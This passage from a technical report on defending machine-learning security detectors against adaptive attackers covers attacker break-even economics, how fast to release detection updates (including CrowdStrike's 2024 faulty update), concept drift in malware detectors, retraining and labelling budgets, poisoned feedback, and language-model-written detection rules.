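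A defender can also change the model over time. *Learning detectors of malicious web requests for intrusion detection in network traffic* (Machlica, Bartos and Sofka, 2017) describes a system whose training is partly random, so each run produces a model with different parameters that relies on different signals. If an attacker finds web addresses that the system doesn't flag, the defender can retrain it to make that discovery useless. This is easier than supporting many models at once, but it helps only until the attacker has probed the new model.

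### Controls outside the model

Defenders can hide or vary a model instead of hardening it, and Raff and colleagues argue that most organisations should put such design choices first. As with the image classifiers discussed earlier, hardening is worthwhile only if attacks are common enough to justify the lost accuracy. Raff and colleagues calculate that a model that is 95% accurate and faces attacks in 1% of cases can give up at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. Their calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. If the defender can cut attacks to 0.1% of cases by other means, the limit falls to about 0.1 points, which few hardened models would meet.

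Raff and colleagues suggest that the defender demand a payment card or a cryptographic key before answering, add hand-written rules that are hard to get round, and retrain regularly so that successful evasions stop working. They also recommend checking whether customers behave as expected. For example, a translation service customer who appears to live in France but asks about many language pairs, none of which include French, deserves a closer look. In one case, fraudsters used stolen photographs and faked video to pass a Chinese tax office's facial recognition checks and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues think that in-person registration and a cryptographic signature would have been a better safeguard than an improved face model.

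To estimate how common attacks are, the defender can have experts carefully label a random sample of the items the detector has classified. If they find no attacks among 3,000 items, the true share of attacks is probably below 0.1%. This only works for attacks the experts can recognise.

The argument for not hardening the model is weaker when a missed attack is much worse than an ordinary error. Raff and colleagues accept that the damage can differ by orders of magnitude, as when a fraudulent borrower moves the money abroad. They recommend hardening for governments, for banks, for companies whose models go into other companies' products, and for detectors that must run on customers' own machines. The last group includes most antivirus software, so their advice and Flake's warning apply to the same products.

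### Secrecy, outside scrutiny and explanations

*On the Economics of Adversarial Machine Learning* supports secrecy most directly, but its finding that a rational defender hides as much as possible comes from a game with only two players. The game leaves out customers deciding which detector to trust, outside researchers who report flaws, and people the detector has wrongly blocked, all of whom need information the defender would hide.

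Secrecy is also unreliable. Carlini and colleagues would allow a secret that is small and easy to replace, but the neural network that compares pictures in the 2019 detector doesn't qualify, because a leak would mean training a new one. The Cylance list was an even worse secret, because the company had shipped it to every customer. A defender can reconcile secrecy with outside scrutiny by giving independent testers full access under a confidentiality agreement, then publishing how much money and time they needed to evade the detector. Customers then learn how good the detector is without attackers learning much about how to beat it.

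Secrecy is harder to reconcile with explanations. People who lose an account or a payment have a strong claim to know why, and may have a legal right to, depending on the country and the decision. One common kind of explanation gives the smallest change that would have led to a different decision, such as a slightly higher income for a rejected loan applicant. Evaders also look for the smallest change that gets an item through. Vorobeychik, in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning*, notes that finding such an explanation and finding an evasion have essentially the same mathematical structure.

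How much an explanation helps an attacker depends on which signal it reveals. If a mail service tells a spammer that a particular phrase caused the block, the spammer can delete the phrase in seconds. If it says the account was blocked because it is only three days old, the spammer has to wait or buy an older one. A defender can therefore explain more of its decisions when its detector relies on signals that are hard to change. When the signals are easy to change, it can give only the general reason and let the person prove their identity or ask for a human review.

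Attackers can also use appeals as queries, because each successful appeal shows what the reviewers accept. The defender can limit appeals per account and have reviewers answer without saying which signal triggered the flag, but the limit has to allow enough appeals for an honest traveller whose logins are flagged in three countries in one week.

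## Deciding when to release new detection content

Some attack will eventually get past a detector, however little it reveals, and the defender then has to decide how quickly to release an update. Releasing it early gives the attacker less time to earn back the cost of evasion, but waiting leaves time to check for mistakes and can make it harder for the attacker to work out what gave the attack away.

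### The break-even window

An attacker's profit from one round is nT(pv − c) − K, the earnings over an open window of T hours minus the retooling cost. Setting the profit to zero and solving for T gives the break-even window:

K / [n(pv − c)]

If the defender closes the window before the break-even point, the attacker loses money on the round. In the invented example, the attacker earned $270 an hour against either detector. The break-even window is therefore about 18.5 hours for detector B, which cost $5,000 to evade, and 44 minutes for detector A, which cost $200.

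Suppose the defender takes 4 hours to notice a new version and 20 hours to release detection content against it. The attacker facing B makes $1,480 a round. If the release time falls to 8 hours, the attacker loses $1,760 a round and has no reason to continue. A smaller improvement might not change the decision. At 15 hours the attacker would still make $130 a round, so the defender has to get the release time below about 14.5 hours.

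With A, even an instant release would leave the attacker a profit of $880, because the attacker earns $1,080 in the 4 hours before the defender notices anything. A faster release would also do little to protect users. Halving the open window from 24 hours to 12 would cut successful attempts only from 554 an hour to 514, because the attacker is back two hours after each block. If the attacker facing B carried on at a loss, the same change would cut successful attempts from 150 an hour to 86.

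Attackers pay for retooling before they know how long the window will last, so they must rely on the average length. If a defender closed nine windows in 12 hours each but left one open for 84 hours over a holiday, the average would be 19.2 hours, and attacking B would be profitable again. An attacker who could predict the holiday would profit even more.

The defender can also lengthen the break-even window. If a rate limit held the attacker to 150 attempts an hour, earnings would fall to about $40 an hour, and recovering A's $200 would take almost five hours. A defender who noticed the attack after four hours would then have nearly an hour to respond. This works only if the attacker can't get around the limit by using more accounts.

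### Where the release time goes

Below are two invented ways for a defender to spend the release time, one taking 20 hours and the other 8.

| Step | Slow | Fast | What saves the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect examples of the attack | 3 hours | 1 hour | Reports from users and other companies |
| Label them as harmful or legitimate | 6 hours | 1 hour | User reports as provisional labels |
| Build a rule, blocklist entry or model | 3 hours | 1 hour | Tools that need no new program code |
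| Test it | 4 hours | 2 hours | Automatic checks on recorded items |
| Roll it out in stages | 3 hours | 3 hours | Nothing |
| Reach every machine | 1 hour | None | Checks against a list on the defender's servers |

The faster defender gets well within B's break-even window while keeping the staged rollout, because it saves most of its time on work done before release.

Collecting examples takes longest when nobody shares them. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) compared how quickly blocklists added the same phishing domains. The earliest was the list of the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry body that pools reports from its members. One public list added the domains a median of 64 days later and another a median of 931 days later, which is too late to stop a campaign that lasts a day.

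Reports also help the largest services. *PhishLang* (2024) describes a phishing detector whose developers reported the pages that commercial tools had missed. After the reports, Google Safe Browsing, which supplies warnings to Chrome, Firefox and Safari, went from detecting 35% of one evasive type of page to 73%, and Microsoft's equivalent went from 18% to 86% on another type. The tools might have found some of these pages on their own with more time. According to *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing*, the results of Chrome's on-device phishing checks also feed the shared Safe Browsing list, so one person's visit to a page can help protect people who use other browsers.

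Labelling is slow because people do much of it. Krasser (2016), chief scientist of the security company CrowdStrike, wrote in a mailing-list post that an attacker may have months to prepare, while the defender must decide within milliseconds or with a few hours' data. A blocklist entry needs only one confirmed page, whereas a retrained model needs many labelled examples, so a defender can release the entry first and rely on it while retraining the model. Facebook avoided some of the manual work by running programs that searched its logs for unusual patterns and fed what they found straight into models still in training. Stein and colleagues say these programs could add new data every second or more often.

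How long an update takes to build depends partly on which signals it uses. Facebook's simplest signals, such as how often a link had appeared in the past hour, were up to date within 10 to 15 milliseconds. Histories of IP addresses and links took 5 to 10 seconds to update. Signals that needed a full day's activity, such as how many different people had posted a link, could be a day old. Stein and colleagues consider the slower signals harder for attackers to adapt to, so a defender might release a rule based on the fast signals and add the slow ones the next day.

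Some testing can continue after the release. Facebook could apply a rule to most of the people it affected and suppress the response for a small "holdout" group. If the rule blocked unwanted friend requests, for example, the company could see whether the holdout group rejected the requests the rule would have blocked.

New detection content reaches every machine immediately if the detector runs on the defender's own servers, as Facebook's did. Facebook also sent clicks on links through its servers, so it could warn people who clicked a phishing link even after the message had reached their inbox. Stein presents this as an answer to the delay in classifying a link as bad.

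### Facebook's case for releasing early

Stein and colleagues argue that a rough classifier now is better than a precise one later. In their example, the defender can respond today, when the attack has reached 1,000 users, with a classifier whose false-positive rate is 2%. Waiting until tomorrow would bring the rate down to 1%, but by then the attack would have reached 100,000 users. Applied to the affected users, these rates give 20 mistakes today and 1,000 tomorrow. Stein and colleagues add that the attack changes while engineers refine the classifier, making the training data less relevant, and that perfecting one classifier delays the response to other attacks.

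The comparison is less clear if the classifier checks everyone's messages, because the number of mistakes then depends on how many legitimate messages it checks. Suppose people send a million legitimate messages a day. Releasing the 2% classifier today would misfile 20,000 of them and spare 99,000 people the attack. That is worthwhile unless misfiling a message is more than about five times as bad as exposing a person to the attack. But if the same classifier ran on all of Facebook's 25 billion daily checks, it could make as many as 500 million mistakes a day.

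A classifier trained in a hurry is safer if it applies only to a narrow set of items. Stein and colleagues report that a classifier trained on noisy data may be poor in general but excellent when a rule limits it to, for example, one channel.

Speed matters most when an attack grows exponentially, like the phishing attack that Facebook detected in its eighth hour. In a simplified version, an attacker sends 100 messages in the first hour and doubles the number every hour. The total is 25,500 after eight hours but only 12,700 after seven, so responding one hour earlier roughly halves it. If the attacker sent the same number of messages every hour, responding one hour earlier would reduce the total by only an eighth.

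### How much harm comes before the block

Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Sunrise to Sunset*, measured this for phishing websites. Many phishing pages load images or other files from the company they imitate, so the company's own records show when people visit the fake page. The researchers worked with a large financial company on a year of these records, from October 2018 to September 2019, which included about 4.8 million visits by people the company could identify as customers. The average attack went as follows:

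| Time from the first victim's visit | Event |
|---|---|
| About 1 hour before | Someone, probably the attacker, tests the page |
| 0 | The first victim visits |
| About 9 hours | Anti-phishing organisations detect the page |
| About 16 hours | Browser warnings reach their full effect |
| About 21 hours | The last victim visits |

By the time the pages were detected, 63% of the victims had already visited them, so most of the harm would have been done even if every browser had blocked the pages at that moment. Browser warnings then took hours to spread. One hour after detection, the pages were still 72% as effective as before. This fell to 44% after two hours and to less than 10% from the seventh hour.

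These figures describe one company's customers, and the method covered only about 39% of the phishing sites known to target that company. The averages also hide a few very large attacks. The largest 10% of attacks accounted for 89% of the victims, and some campaigns ran for as long as nine months.

The measurements also suggest a way to reduce the harm after customers have visited the page. About 7% of the identified customers later suffered a fraudulent transaction, on average five days after their visit, though the earliest came within an hour. A company that knows who visited can secure those accounts before the thief uses them, as Oest and colleagues did during the study. In the invented example, halving the value of each success from 50 cents to 25 would cut the attacker's earnings to $120 an hour and lengthen B's break-even window from 18.5 hours to almost 42. The attacker would then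 lose money even with the slow release time of 20 hours.

More recent measurements suggest that many phishing pages disappear before a blocklist can add them. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *7 Days Later*, checked 286,237 phishing addresses every 30 minutes over five months, starting when each appeared in the APWG's reports. Half of the pages were gone within about five and a half hours, but the average lifespan was 54 hours because some stayed up for weeks. Pages imitating the US Postal Service had a median lifespan of under two hours, compared with almost nine hours for those imitating Facebook.

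Safe Browsing's list included only 18.4% of the addresses, and it added 84% of those after the page was gone, so it listed about 3% of the pages while they were still up. A late entry can still help, since 3.2% of the pages came back after a long interruption. Lee and colleagues note that Google isn't a member of the APWG, which might explain part of the gap. They also used the version of the list that browsers download, so they may have underestimated the protection that Chrome users get from newer checks.

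Chrome used to compare web addresses with a list on the user's device, which it updated every 30 to 60 minutes. Google (2024) said that most unsafe sites now existed for less than ten minutes. Even if Google listed such a site the moment it appeared, a browser that updated every 30 minutes would receive the entry within ten minutes only about a third of the time, and one that updated every hour about a sixth of the time. Chrome therefore began to check addresses against a list on Google's servers. To protect privacy, it sends part of a coded form of the address through another company's server, so that Google doesn't see who sent it. If the requests fail repeatedly, Chrome goes back to the downloaded list for a while.

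Google's *Browse safely with real-time protection on Chrome* says the company expected the change to block 25% more phishing attempts. This is the developer's forecast, not a measured result. The post also says the "average" malicious site lasts less than ten minutes, which doesn't mean that most do, and neither post explains how the lifetimes were measured. Google's figure is hard to compare with that of Lee and colleagues, who counted only reported phishing pages and checked them every half hour, too rarely to measure lifetimes of a few minutes.

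Real-time checks remove the wait for each device to update, but they can block only sites that Google has already confirmed as unsafe. When a phishing page stays online for only minutes, the defender needs detection rules that also cover the attacker's next page. *PhishLumos* (2025) describes a system that starts from one phishing address and writes rules meant to cover the rest of the campaign. In the median campaign, the rules covered all the known addresses. They also matched 77,391 addresses that weren't in the original data, and 80.5% of these were later flagged as malicious by at least one of about 90 security products.

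The developers take the remaining fifth as evidence of sophisticated phishing, but some of those sites may have been legitimate. The rules produced no false positives on a list of top-ranking websites. That is reassuring, but the test is limited because smaller sites are probably more likely to share servers or page designs with a phishing campaign.

### Holding back the response

After detecting a cheat program, a game company may record who uses it, let them keep playing for weeks, and then ban them all at once. If the company banned players immediately, the seller of the program could tell which recent change had exposed it. After a month, many changes could explain the bans. Buyers also can't trust a seller's claim that a cheat is undetected, since the company may have detected it weeks before banning anyone.

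Cheating continues while a company delays bans. Suppose immediate bans stop a cheat after one day and the seller needs two days to repair it, so the cheat works a third of the time. If the company waits 28 days before banning anyone, the repair would have to take 56 days to keep cheating at the same level. If the repair took two weeks, the cheat would work two-thirds of the time. Delaying bans increases cheating unless the repair time grows by at least the same factor as the time before the bans.

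Delay can also make cheating cheaper for the buyer. A $60 account costs $60 a day if the company bans it after one day, but about $4 a day if it lasts two weeks.

Outsiders can't easily check whether ban waves work. They may see how many accounts a company bans, but not when it detected each one or how long the sellers took to recover. In the closest argument from Facebook, Stein and colleagues recommend hiding responses to delay attackers' reactions, but they don't say how much longer attackers took to react.

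A defender can sometimes get the benefit of a delay without leaving victims exposed. Facebook did this when it let a suspected phisher see messages that nobody else received, and a game company could quietly match suspected cheats against each other. Simply waiting would be a bad choice against a phishing campaign that reaches most of its victims within nine hours.

### When a fast release goes wrong

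In July 2024, CrowdStrike released an update that crashed millions of computers. Its Falcon program, which monitors customers' machines for attacks, receives updates in two ways. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that learned models ship with new versions of the program, which go first to the company's own machines, then to early adopters, and then to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Behavioural rules, which the company calls Rapid Response Content, skipped these stages and came directly from its servers so that the company could react quickly to new threats.

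At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out two new rules through the fast route. One of them crashed Windows, and the company withdrew the update 78 minutes later, at 05:27. TechTarget's news report *CrowdStrike* cites Microsoft's estimate that the update affected about 8.5 million Windows devices, under 1% of the total, and describes serious disruption at hospitals and airlines.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to rules that could refer to 21 pieces of information when the program supplied only 20. The automated tests and four earlier updates of the same type, released in March and April, didn't expose the mismatch because their rules accepted any value in the 21st position, so the program never had to look for it. One of the July rules required a particular value, so the program tried to read a 21st item that didn't exist, and the computer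 crashed. The software that checked each update before release had approved the rule because it was written on the assumption that the program supplied 21 items.

The company relied partly on the earlier successes when it decided to release the update, but those successes gave no information about the part of the program that failed. Test sets of past attacks have the same weakness.

Withdrawing the update stopped further crashes but didn't repair the machines that were already stuck restarting. About 99% of the usual number of machines were back online by 29 July, ten days later. Releasing the update quickly also had little benefit. Its purpose was to gather data on possible new attack techniques, so there was no growing attack to weigh against a few hours' delay.

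CrowdStrike then made the program check how many items it has before reading them, and began testing every new rule in the program itself. It also introduced staged releases, in which a new rule goes to a small "canary" group first and then to progressively larger ones. At each stage the company waits, collects data on crashes, false positives and performance, and withdraws the rule if something goes wrong. If the July update had gone first to a random 1% of the machines it eventually reached, and monitoring had stopped it there, it would have affected about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million.

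By the following year, according to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025), an automated system was managing these stages. Customers could set different schedules for test machines and critical ones, or keep a machine on a particular version of the content. The Falcon program could also detect repeated crashes and switch to a safe mode. But a hospital that keeps its machines on last month's content lacks protection against this month's attacks. Staging also gives an attacker with a machine in the first group an early look at the new detection, although the defender can reduce this risk by starting with its own machines.

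### Choosing a release speed

The defender can compare the harm that continues during a staged release with the harm that a faulty release could do. Staging is worthwhile when

q × s × F > H × d

where q is the chance that the content has a fault that early monitoring would catch, F is the damage if the fault reached everyone, s is the share of that damage that staging would prevent, H is the harm the attack does per hour, and d is the extra delay in hours.

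Suppose a release goes to 1% of machines for one hour, to 10% for the next two, and then to all of them. Weighted by the share of machines left unprotected at each stage, the delay adds the equivalent of 2.79 hours to the open window. With 600 successful attacks an hour doing $2 of damage each, staging costs about $3,350. If a fault could do $50 of damage on each of a million machines, staging is worthwhile if more than about one release in 15,000 has such a fault. But if the update only adds a web address to a list on the defender's own servers, and a mistake would do $5,000 of damage before someone corrected it, the chance of a mistake would have to exceed two-thirds to justify staging, so the defender should add the address at once.

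Fast release suits detection content that is narrow and easy to undo, especially when the attack is growing. Staged release suits retrained models and anything that runs on other people's machines. Models retrained routinely, rather than in response to a particular attack, can almost always be released in stages. A defender should delay the visible response only if victims are protected in the meantime, or if the delay is likely to lengthen the attackers' retooling time by at least the same factor as it lengthens the time their current attack works.

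One attack may call for all of these. A defender could block a phishing address immediately, release a retrained model in stages, and delay closing accounts where doing so would alert the attacker. If the time to notice an attack is already longer than the break-even window, as with detector A, releasing faster won't make the attacker quit. The defender should then choose the safer release and work on noticing attacks sooner or finding signals that cost more to change.

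## Maintaining a detector while attackers keep adapting

Attackers start looking for a way past new detection content as soon as it is deployed, and the legitimate items that the detector checks also keep changing. Without updates, a detector therefore tends to make more mistakes over time. Engineers call the cause concept drift, which means that current items no longer resemble the training data.

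### Why accuracy decays

Only some changes in malware are attempts at evasion. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) separates these from ordinary development, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and from changes in development tools, such as a new compiler that alters the finished file. Legitimate software also changes for the last two reasons.

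Some malware developers deliberately adapt to detectors. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that malware developers often upload early versions to services such as VirusTotal and keep revising them until no product flags them.

Drift can come from new malware families (groups of closely related programs) or from new versions of old ones. Saul and colleagues trained a decision-tree model on Windows files from up to September 2019 and tested it on files from the next twelve months. The model missed 3.6% of the malware from families in its training data in the first test month and 15.3% in the last. Over the same period, the share of malware from new families rose from 3% to 15%. Overall, the model missed about 5% of malware at the start and 17% at the end. About three quarters of the malware it missed in the last month came from families it had trained on, so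 a defender who watched only for new families would overlook most of the missed malware.

Datasets like this one don't record why an author changed a program, but the timing and pattern of detection errors can offer clues. If misses rise a few days after a detector release, and only for the attack the release targeted, evasion is the likely cause. If they rise across unrelated attacks just after an operating system update, the update is a better explanation. A rise in false positives suggests legitimate items have changed.

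Retraining a detector on fresh examples can correct ordinary drift, but an evasive attacker will adapt to the retrained model too, so the defender may also need signals that are harder to manipulate.

### Testing in time order

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured how much a random split into training and test sets hides a detector's decay over time. The data were 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. The study tested DREBIN, described earlier, and MaMaDroid, which looks at the order in which an app's functions call each other. It reports F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are high only if both precision and recall are high.

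DREBIN scored 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83 when random splits put apps from 2014, 2015 and 2016 into both the training and test data. The scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32 when the researchers trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016.

Pendlebury and colleagues set three conditions for a realistic test:

- Every training item is older than every test item.
- The malicious and legitimate items in each test period come from the same period. Otherwise a model may simply learn to tell old apps from new ones.
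- The test data contain a realistic share of malware.

Testing on data in time order can still hide a detector's decay if the share of malware is wrong. With 90% malware in both training and test data, MaMaDroid scored 0.97 on random splits and 0.96 in time order. Precision stayed high regardless of the model's predictions because there were so few legitimate apps to flag by mistake.

To compare detectors over a period, Pendlebury and colleagues average the monthly scores. If f(k) is the score in month k and there are N months, the "area under time" is

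AUT = [1/(N − 1)] × the sum, for k = 1 to N − 1, of [f(k) + f(k + 1)]/2

A detector that never made a mistake would have an AUT of 1. The detector with the highest AUT may not be the best at first. Over two years, a neural network using DREBIN's signals averaged 0.64 and DREBIN averaged 0.58, but DREBIN did better in the first few months. A defender who retrains often might reasonably choose DREBIN, while one who rarely retrains might choose the neural network.

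### Recent measurements of decay

Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, extended the test to more than a decade with just over a million Android apps. They trained detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014. The detector that did best on other apps from those two years missed 1.7% of the malware among them. It missed 51% of the malware from 2016 and 2017, and 64% from 2018 to 2025. Its false-positive rate fell from 2.7% to 1.3%, because it became more likely to label any app benign.

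Operators would not leave a detector unchanged for that long, and the results varied widely from year to year. On an older collection, covering 2012 to 2018, the same type of model went from missing 22% of malware to 45%. The speed of decay on one dataset therefore poorly predicts the speed on another.

Two papers report different results for CL-Malware, a detector that its operators update with newly labelled apps. *MARD* (2026) reported an F1 score of around 90% from 2017 to 2019 but an accuracy of 71% in 2021. *Moirae* (2026) reported that accuracy fell from 92.5% in 2017 to 61.5% in 2021. Both papers present competing systems, and both used apps from the same archive. Both found a large decline, but the gap of about ten points in 2021 shows how much the results depend on which apps the testers choose and how they train the detector.

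A change in the ratio of malicious to legitimate apps can also look like decay. *Better Call Graphs* (2025) found that performance fell as the gap between training and test apps grew, but warned that its 2021 data contained 3,897 legitimate apps and only 52 malicious ones. Precision falls when malware is rarer, even if the detector hasn't changed. The share of malware missed doesn't depend on this ratio, so it is a safer figure to track.

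### Reacting to attacks and preparing for them

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of research on attacking machine learning, uses email spam to show what happens when a defender only reacts to attacks. Spammers first got past text filters by misspelling suspicious words and adding innocent ones. In 2005 they began putting the message inside a picture, where text filters couldn't read it.

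Image spam grew quickly in 2006 and 2007. Defenders responded with signatures of known spam pictures and software that extracted the text from the pictures. Spammers then covered the pictures with random noise, much like the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated programs. The noise defeated the signatures by making each copy different, and it made the text hard to extract. Defenders next trained classifiers on simple visual features of the pictures.

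The volume of image spam has since declined, but Biggio and Roli don't show that the classifiers caused this, and they note that spammers kept inventing other tricks. Spammers can automatically add noise to every picture with almost no effort, so the signatures probably delayed them only briefly. The later classifiers didn't need to read the text or recognise a particular picture, so evading them would have required a different kind of change.

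In each round, spammers could evade detection until the defence caught up. Biggio and Roli recommend that designers shorten the contest by anticipating attacks. Before releasing a detector, designers should identify the likely threats, simulate the attacks, add countermeasures where necessary and repeat the process.

Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2014), in *An Evasion and Counter-Evasion Study in Malicious Websites Detection*, tested this approach on 40 days of data that included 17,091 malicious websites. A decision tree using 124 signals, such as the length of a web address and the time a page took to load, missed 0.8% of malicious sites and flagged 0.1% of legitimate ones. A simulated attacker with a copy of the tree then raised the share of missed sites to 88–95% by changing an average of four to seven signals per site.

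For their defence, proactive training, Xu and colleagues disguised known malicious sites, trained a new tree on the result, and repeated this eight times. The final detector flagged a site if the original tree or most of the nine trees did. The attacker and the defender could each choose between two disguising methods. The table gives the results when both sides built on all their earlier disguises in each round, which was the defender's best strategy overall.

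| Situation | Malicious sites missed | Legitimate sites flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.3–0.6% | 0.2–0.7% |
| Attacker uses the method that the defender simulated | 4–10% | About 3% |
| Attacker uses the other method | 27–70% | 4–11% |

Proactive training worked well when the defender had guessed the attacker's method and much less well otherwise. After a wrong guess, the detector missed up to 81% of malicious sites with some strategies. Even after a right guess, it flagged 3% of legitimate sites, which would be too many for most web browsers because those sites came from a list of the 10,000 most popular. Xu and colleagues also tested evasion only by changing the signals' values, within limits they had set to keep the attack working, and did not build disguised websites.

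Simulating future attacks requires guessing which methods attackers will use, so a defender should simulate several, including those that human testers found before release. Reacting to attacks as they appear requires no guesses, but it can't protect people whom an attack reaches before the detector is updated. Preparation is most useful where attacks would do the most harm during that time, but the defender still has to react to attacks nobody foresaw.

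### How relative speed changes the game

*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar et al., 2021) studies what happens when one side updates much faster than the other. The defender chooses a model, θ, to keep its loss L(μ, θ) low, and the attackers choose how to alter their items, μ, to keep their loss R(μ, θ) low. Game theorists call the side that commits first the leader and the side that responds the follower.

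The side that adapts more slowly ends up as the leader, in effect moving first. Suppose a company retrains its spam filter every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week. For most of the week, the spammers face a filter that has already adjusted to their latest emails, so they do best by choosing emails that will still work after the adjustment. If the filter instead stays in place for months, the spammers can adapt fully to it, so the defender has to choose a filter that will hold up after they do. Zrnic and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, both sides' choices settle into the outcome expected when the slower side leads.

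The slow defender is called "proactive" and the fast one "reactive". The terms refer here only to update speed, so a fast defender can also simulate attacks in advance.

Leading is not always an advantage. Their simplest example is a scoring model with a signal that attackers can shift by up to B units. Take B = 3 and suppose that, without manipulation, the ideal weight on the signal would be 1. If the attackers shift it by m units and the defender then retrains, the best weight is 1/(1 + m²). The attackers' gain is the shift times the weight:

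m/(1 + m²)

The attackers' gain is largest at m = 1, where it equals 0.5. Attackers who expect a quick response hold back to this level, because a bigger shift would lead the defender to give the signal very little weight. If the defender has to commit first, it must expect the full shift of 3 and lower the weight to 0.1. The attackers then gain only 0.3, but the defender's avoidable error rises from 0.25 to 0.45 because the model uses a good signal so little.

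Both sides do better here when the defender is fast. Zrnic and colleagues prove that this order of play is never worse for either side in logistic regression, a common type of classifier. That is good if the "attackers" are loan applicants improving their credit scores, a case the paper also covers, but less so if they are criminals, because the defender wants them to quit, not earn more. The model limits manipulation but includes no fixed retooling cost, so it can't show whether frequent updates would make attackers quit.

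The other assumptions are also demanding. Attackers must adapt at a fixed pace that the defender can observe, but real attackers can choose their own pace. Zrnic and colleagues point out that if both sides wanted to lead, each might keep waiting for the other. One side must also adapt much faster than the other. In the simulations, the faster side made 100 or 200 updates for each one by the slower side. Finally, both sides must learn good responses over time. Dalvi and colleagues' spammer reacted to each new filter without anticipating the next, and the contest kept moving back and forth between two levels.

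### How often to retrain

A defender can retrain on a fixed schedule or whenever a monitor detects drift. To set a schedule, suppose each retraining costs C and that the daily harm from errors grows by g for every day since the last one. Retraining every T days then costs C/T + gT/2 a day on average, which is lowest at

T = √(2C/g)

If retraining costs $4,000 and the daily harm grows by $20 each day (both invented figures), the best interval between retrainings is 20 days. Halving the cost of retraining shortens it to about 14 days. This calculation applies to gradual drift, but successful evasion makes harm jump within hours and calls for an emergency release regardless of the schedule.

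Much of the work of retraining is labelling. Pendlebury and colleagues compared several monthly labelling budgets over the two test years, each time choosing the apps the detector was least certain about. The budget in the third column is based on an estimate they cite that an average company can label 80 items a day by hand.

| Share of new apps labelled | Apps labelled in two years | Labelling days a month | DREBIN's AUT | MaMaDroid's AUT |
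|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 1% | 709 | 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 5% | 3,589 | 1.9 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 10% | 7,189 | 3.7 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 25% | 17,989 | 9.4 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| All | 71,988 | 37.5 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

For DREBIN, less than half a day of labelling a month achieved more than half of the possible improvement, and labelling more than a quarter of the apps brought no further improvement. Even with full retraining, DREBIN scored well below the 0.91 it reached on random splits. An extended version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), also concludes that retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

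Pendlebury and colleagues also tried letting the detector leave apps unclassified when its prediction was uncertain. DREBIN's average rose to 0.72 without any new labels, but someone would have to inspect the 10,283 quarantined apps, about one in seven. MaMaDroid's average fell slightly, to 0.28, so a defender should test this option before relying on it.

### Which items to label

Choosing the most uncertain items is efficient, but an attacker who knew about it could send thousands of borderline items to use up the analysts' time. Random selection is harder to exploit this way and may work nearly as well. Saul and colleagues report earlier work on Windows malware in which retraining each month on a random 1% of new files did about as well as more elaborate selection methods.

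A random sample also includes items that the detector confidently passes, and the best-disguised attacks are among these. A sensible compromise is to label some items that the detector is uncertain about and some chosen at random.

### When to retire old detections

A rule can keep flagging a few legitimate items every month after the attack it was written to catch has stopped. But if the defender removes the rule, an attacker can return to the old method without retooling. Dalvi and colleagues' spammer benefited from this whenever the filter went back to trusting innocent words.

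Retraining can unintentionally have the same effect if the new training data contain only recent attacks. Haque and colleagues describe earlier research in which malware classifiers trained on successive batches of data lost what they had learned from earlier batches, and mixing old examples into the new batches helped.

To decide whether to keep an old rule, the defender can compare the monthly cost of its false alarms with the chance that the attack returns that month multiplied by the damage it would do. In this report's invented example, an attack makes 600 successful attempts an hour at $2 of damage each and runs for 24 hours before the defender blocks it, doing $28,800 of damage. If the rule raises five false alarms a month at $70 each, it costs $350 a month and is worth keeping as long as the chance of a return is above about 1.2% a month.

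The defender can also set the rule to log matches without blocking anything. This doesn't harm legitimate users, and if the attack returns, the defender notices at once and has a tested response ready.

### Noticing poisoned feedback

A detector that learns from recent data also learns from anything attackers add to that data. Biggio and Roli distinguish evasion, in which the attacker can alter only the items that the detector judges, from poisoning, in which the attacker can also alter the training data. For instance, a phisher might use fake accounts to report phishing messages as legitimate so that the next model accepts them.

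Defenders can keep a set of items that experts have labelled and that user feedback can't change. If a retrained model misses many more of the known attacks in this set than the old model did, the defender should hold it back and examine the new training data. A subtle attack may let through only one new kind of item and leave the results on old attacks unchanged, so experts should also relabel a random sample of recent feedback. If feedback is normally wrong 1% of the time, they would expect two errors among 200 labels. If they find ten, the defender should find out which accounts the errors came from.

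Some defenders also run a drift detector, a separate model that picks out unfamiliar items for labelling. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) points out that a successful attack then has to work against both models, and describes attacks that worked on the classifier but did poorly against the drift detector. Disagreement between the two models is therefore a useful warning.

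### Generative AI and the speed of each side

Language models can now do part of the defender's work. Saul and colleagues ran malware in an isolated environment, gave a Google model the reports of what each program had done, and asked it to write detection rules. It wrote 13,998 rules from 4,307 malicious files. The researchers kept the 8,648 that worked and raised no false alarms on 7,006 legitimate files.

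Checking the rules was essential. When the language model judged files directly, it wrongly flagged 8.8% of a sample of legitimate ones, including a program that changed a computer's internet settings. A rule flagging such changes matched 2.3% of the legitimate files.

Trident takes a majority vote between the rules, the language model and the decision tree. Over the twelve test months its F1 score stayed at about 0.975, while the tree alone fell from 0.975 to 0.91. Trident needed no new labels, yet it slightly outperformed a tree retrained every month on newly labelled files. Saul and colleagues attribute this to the rules' focus on behaviour, which is harder to change than the contents of a file. The rules mostly missed programs that crashed or did little in the isolated environment. Some malware is known to recognise such an environment and stay inactive.

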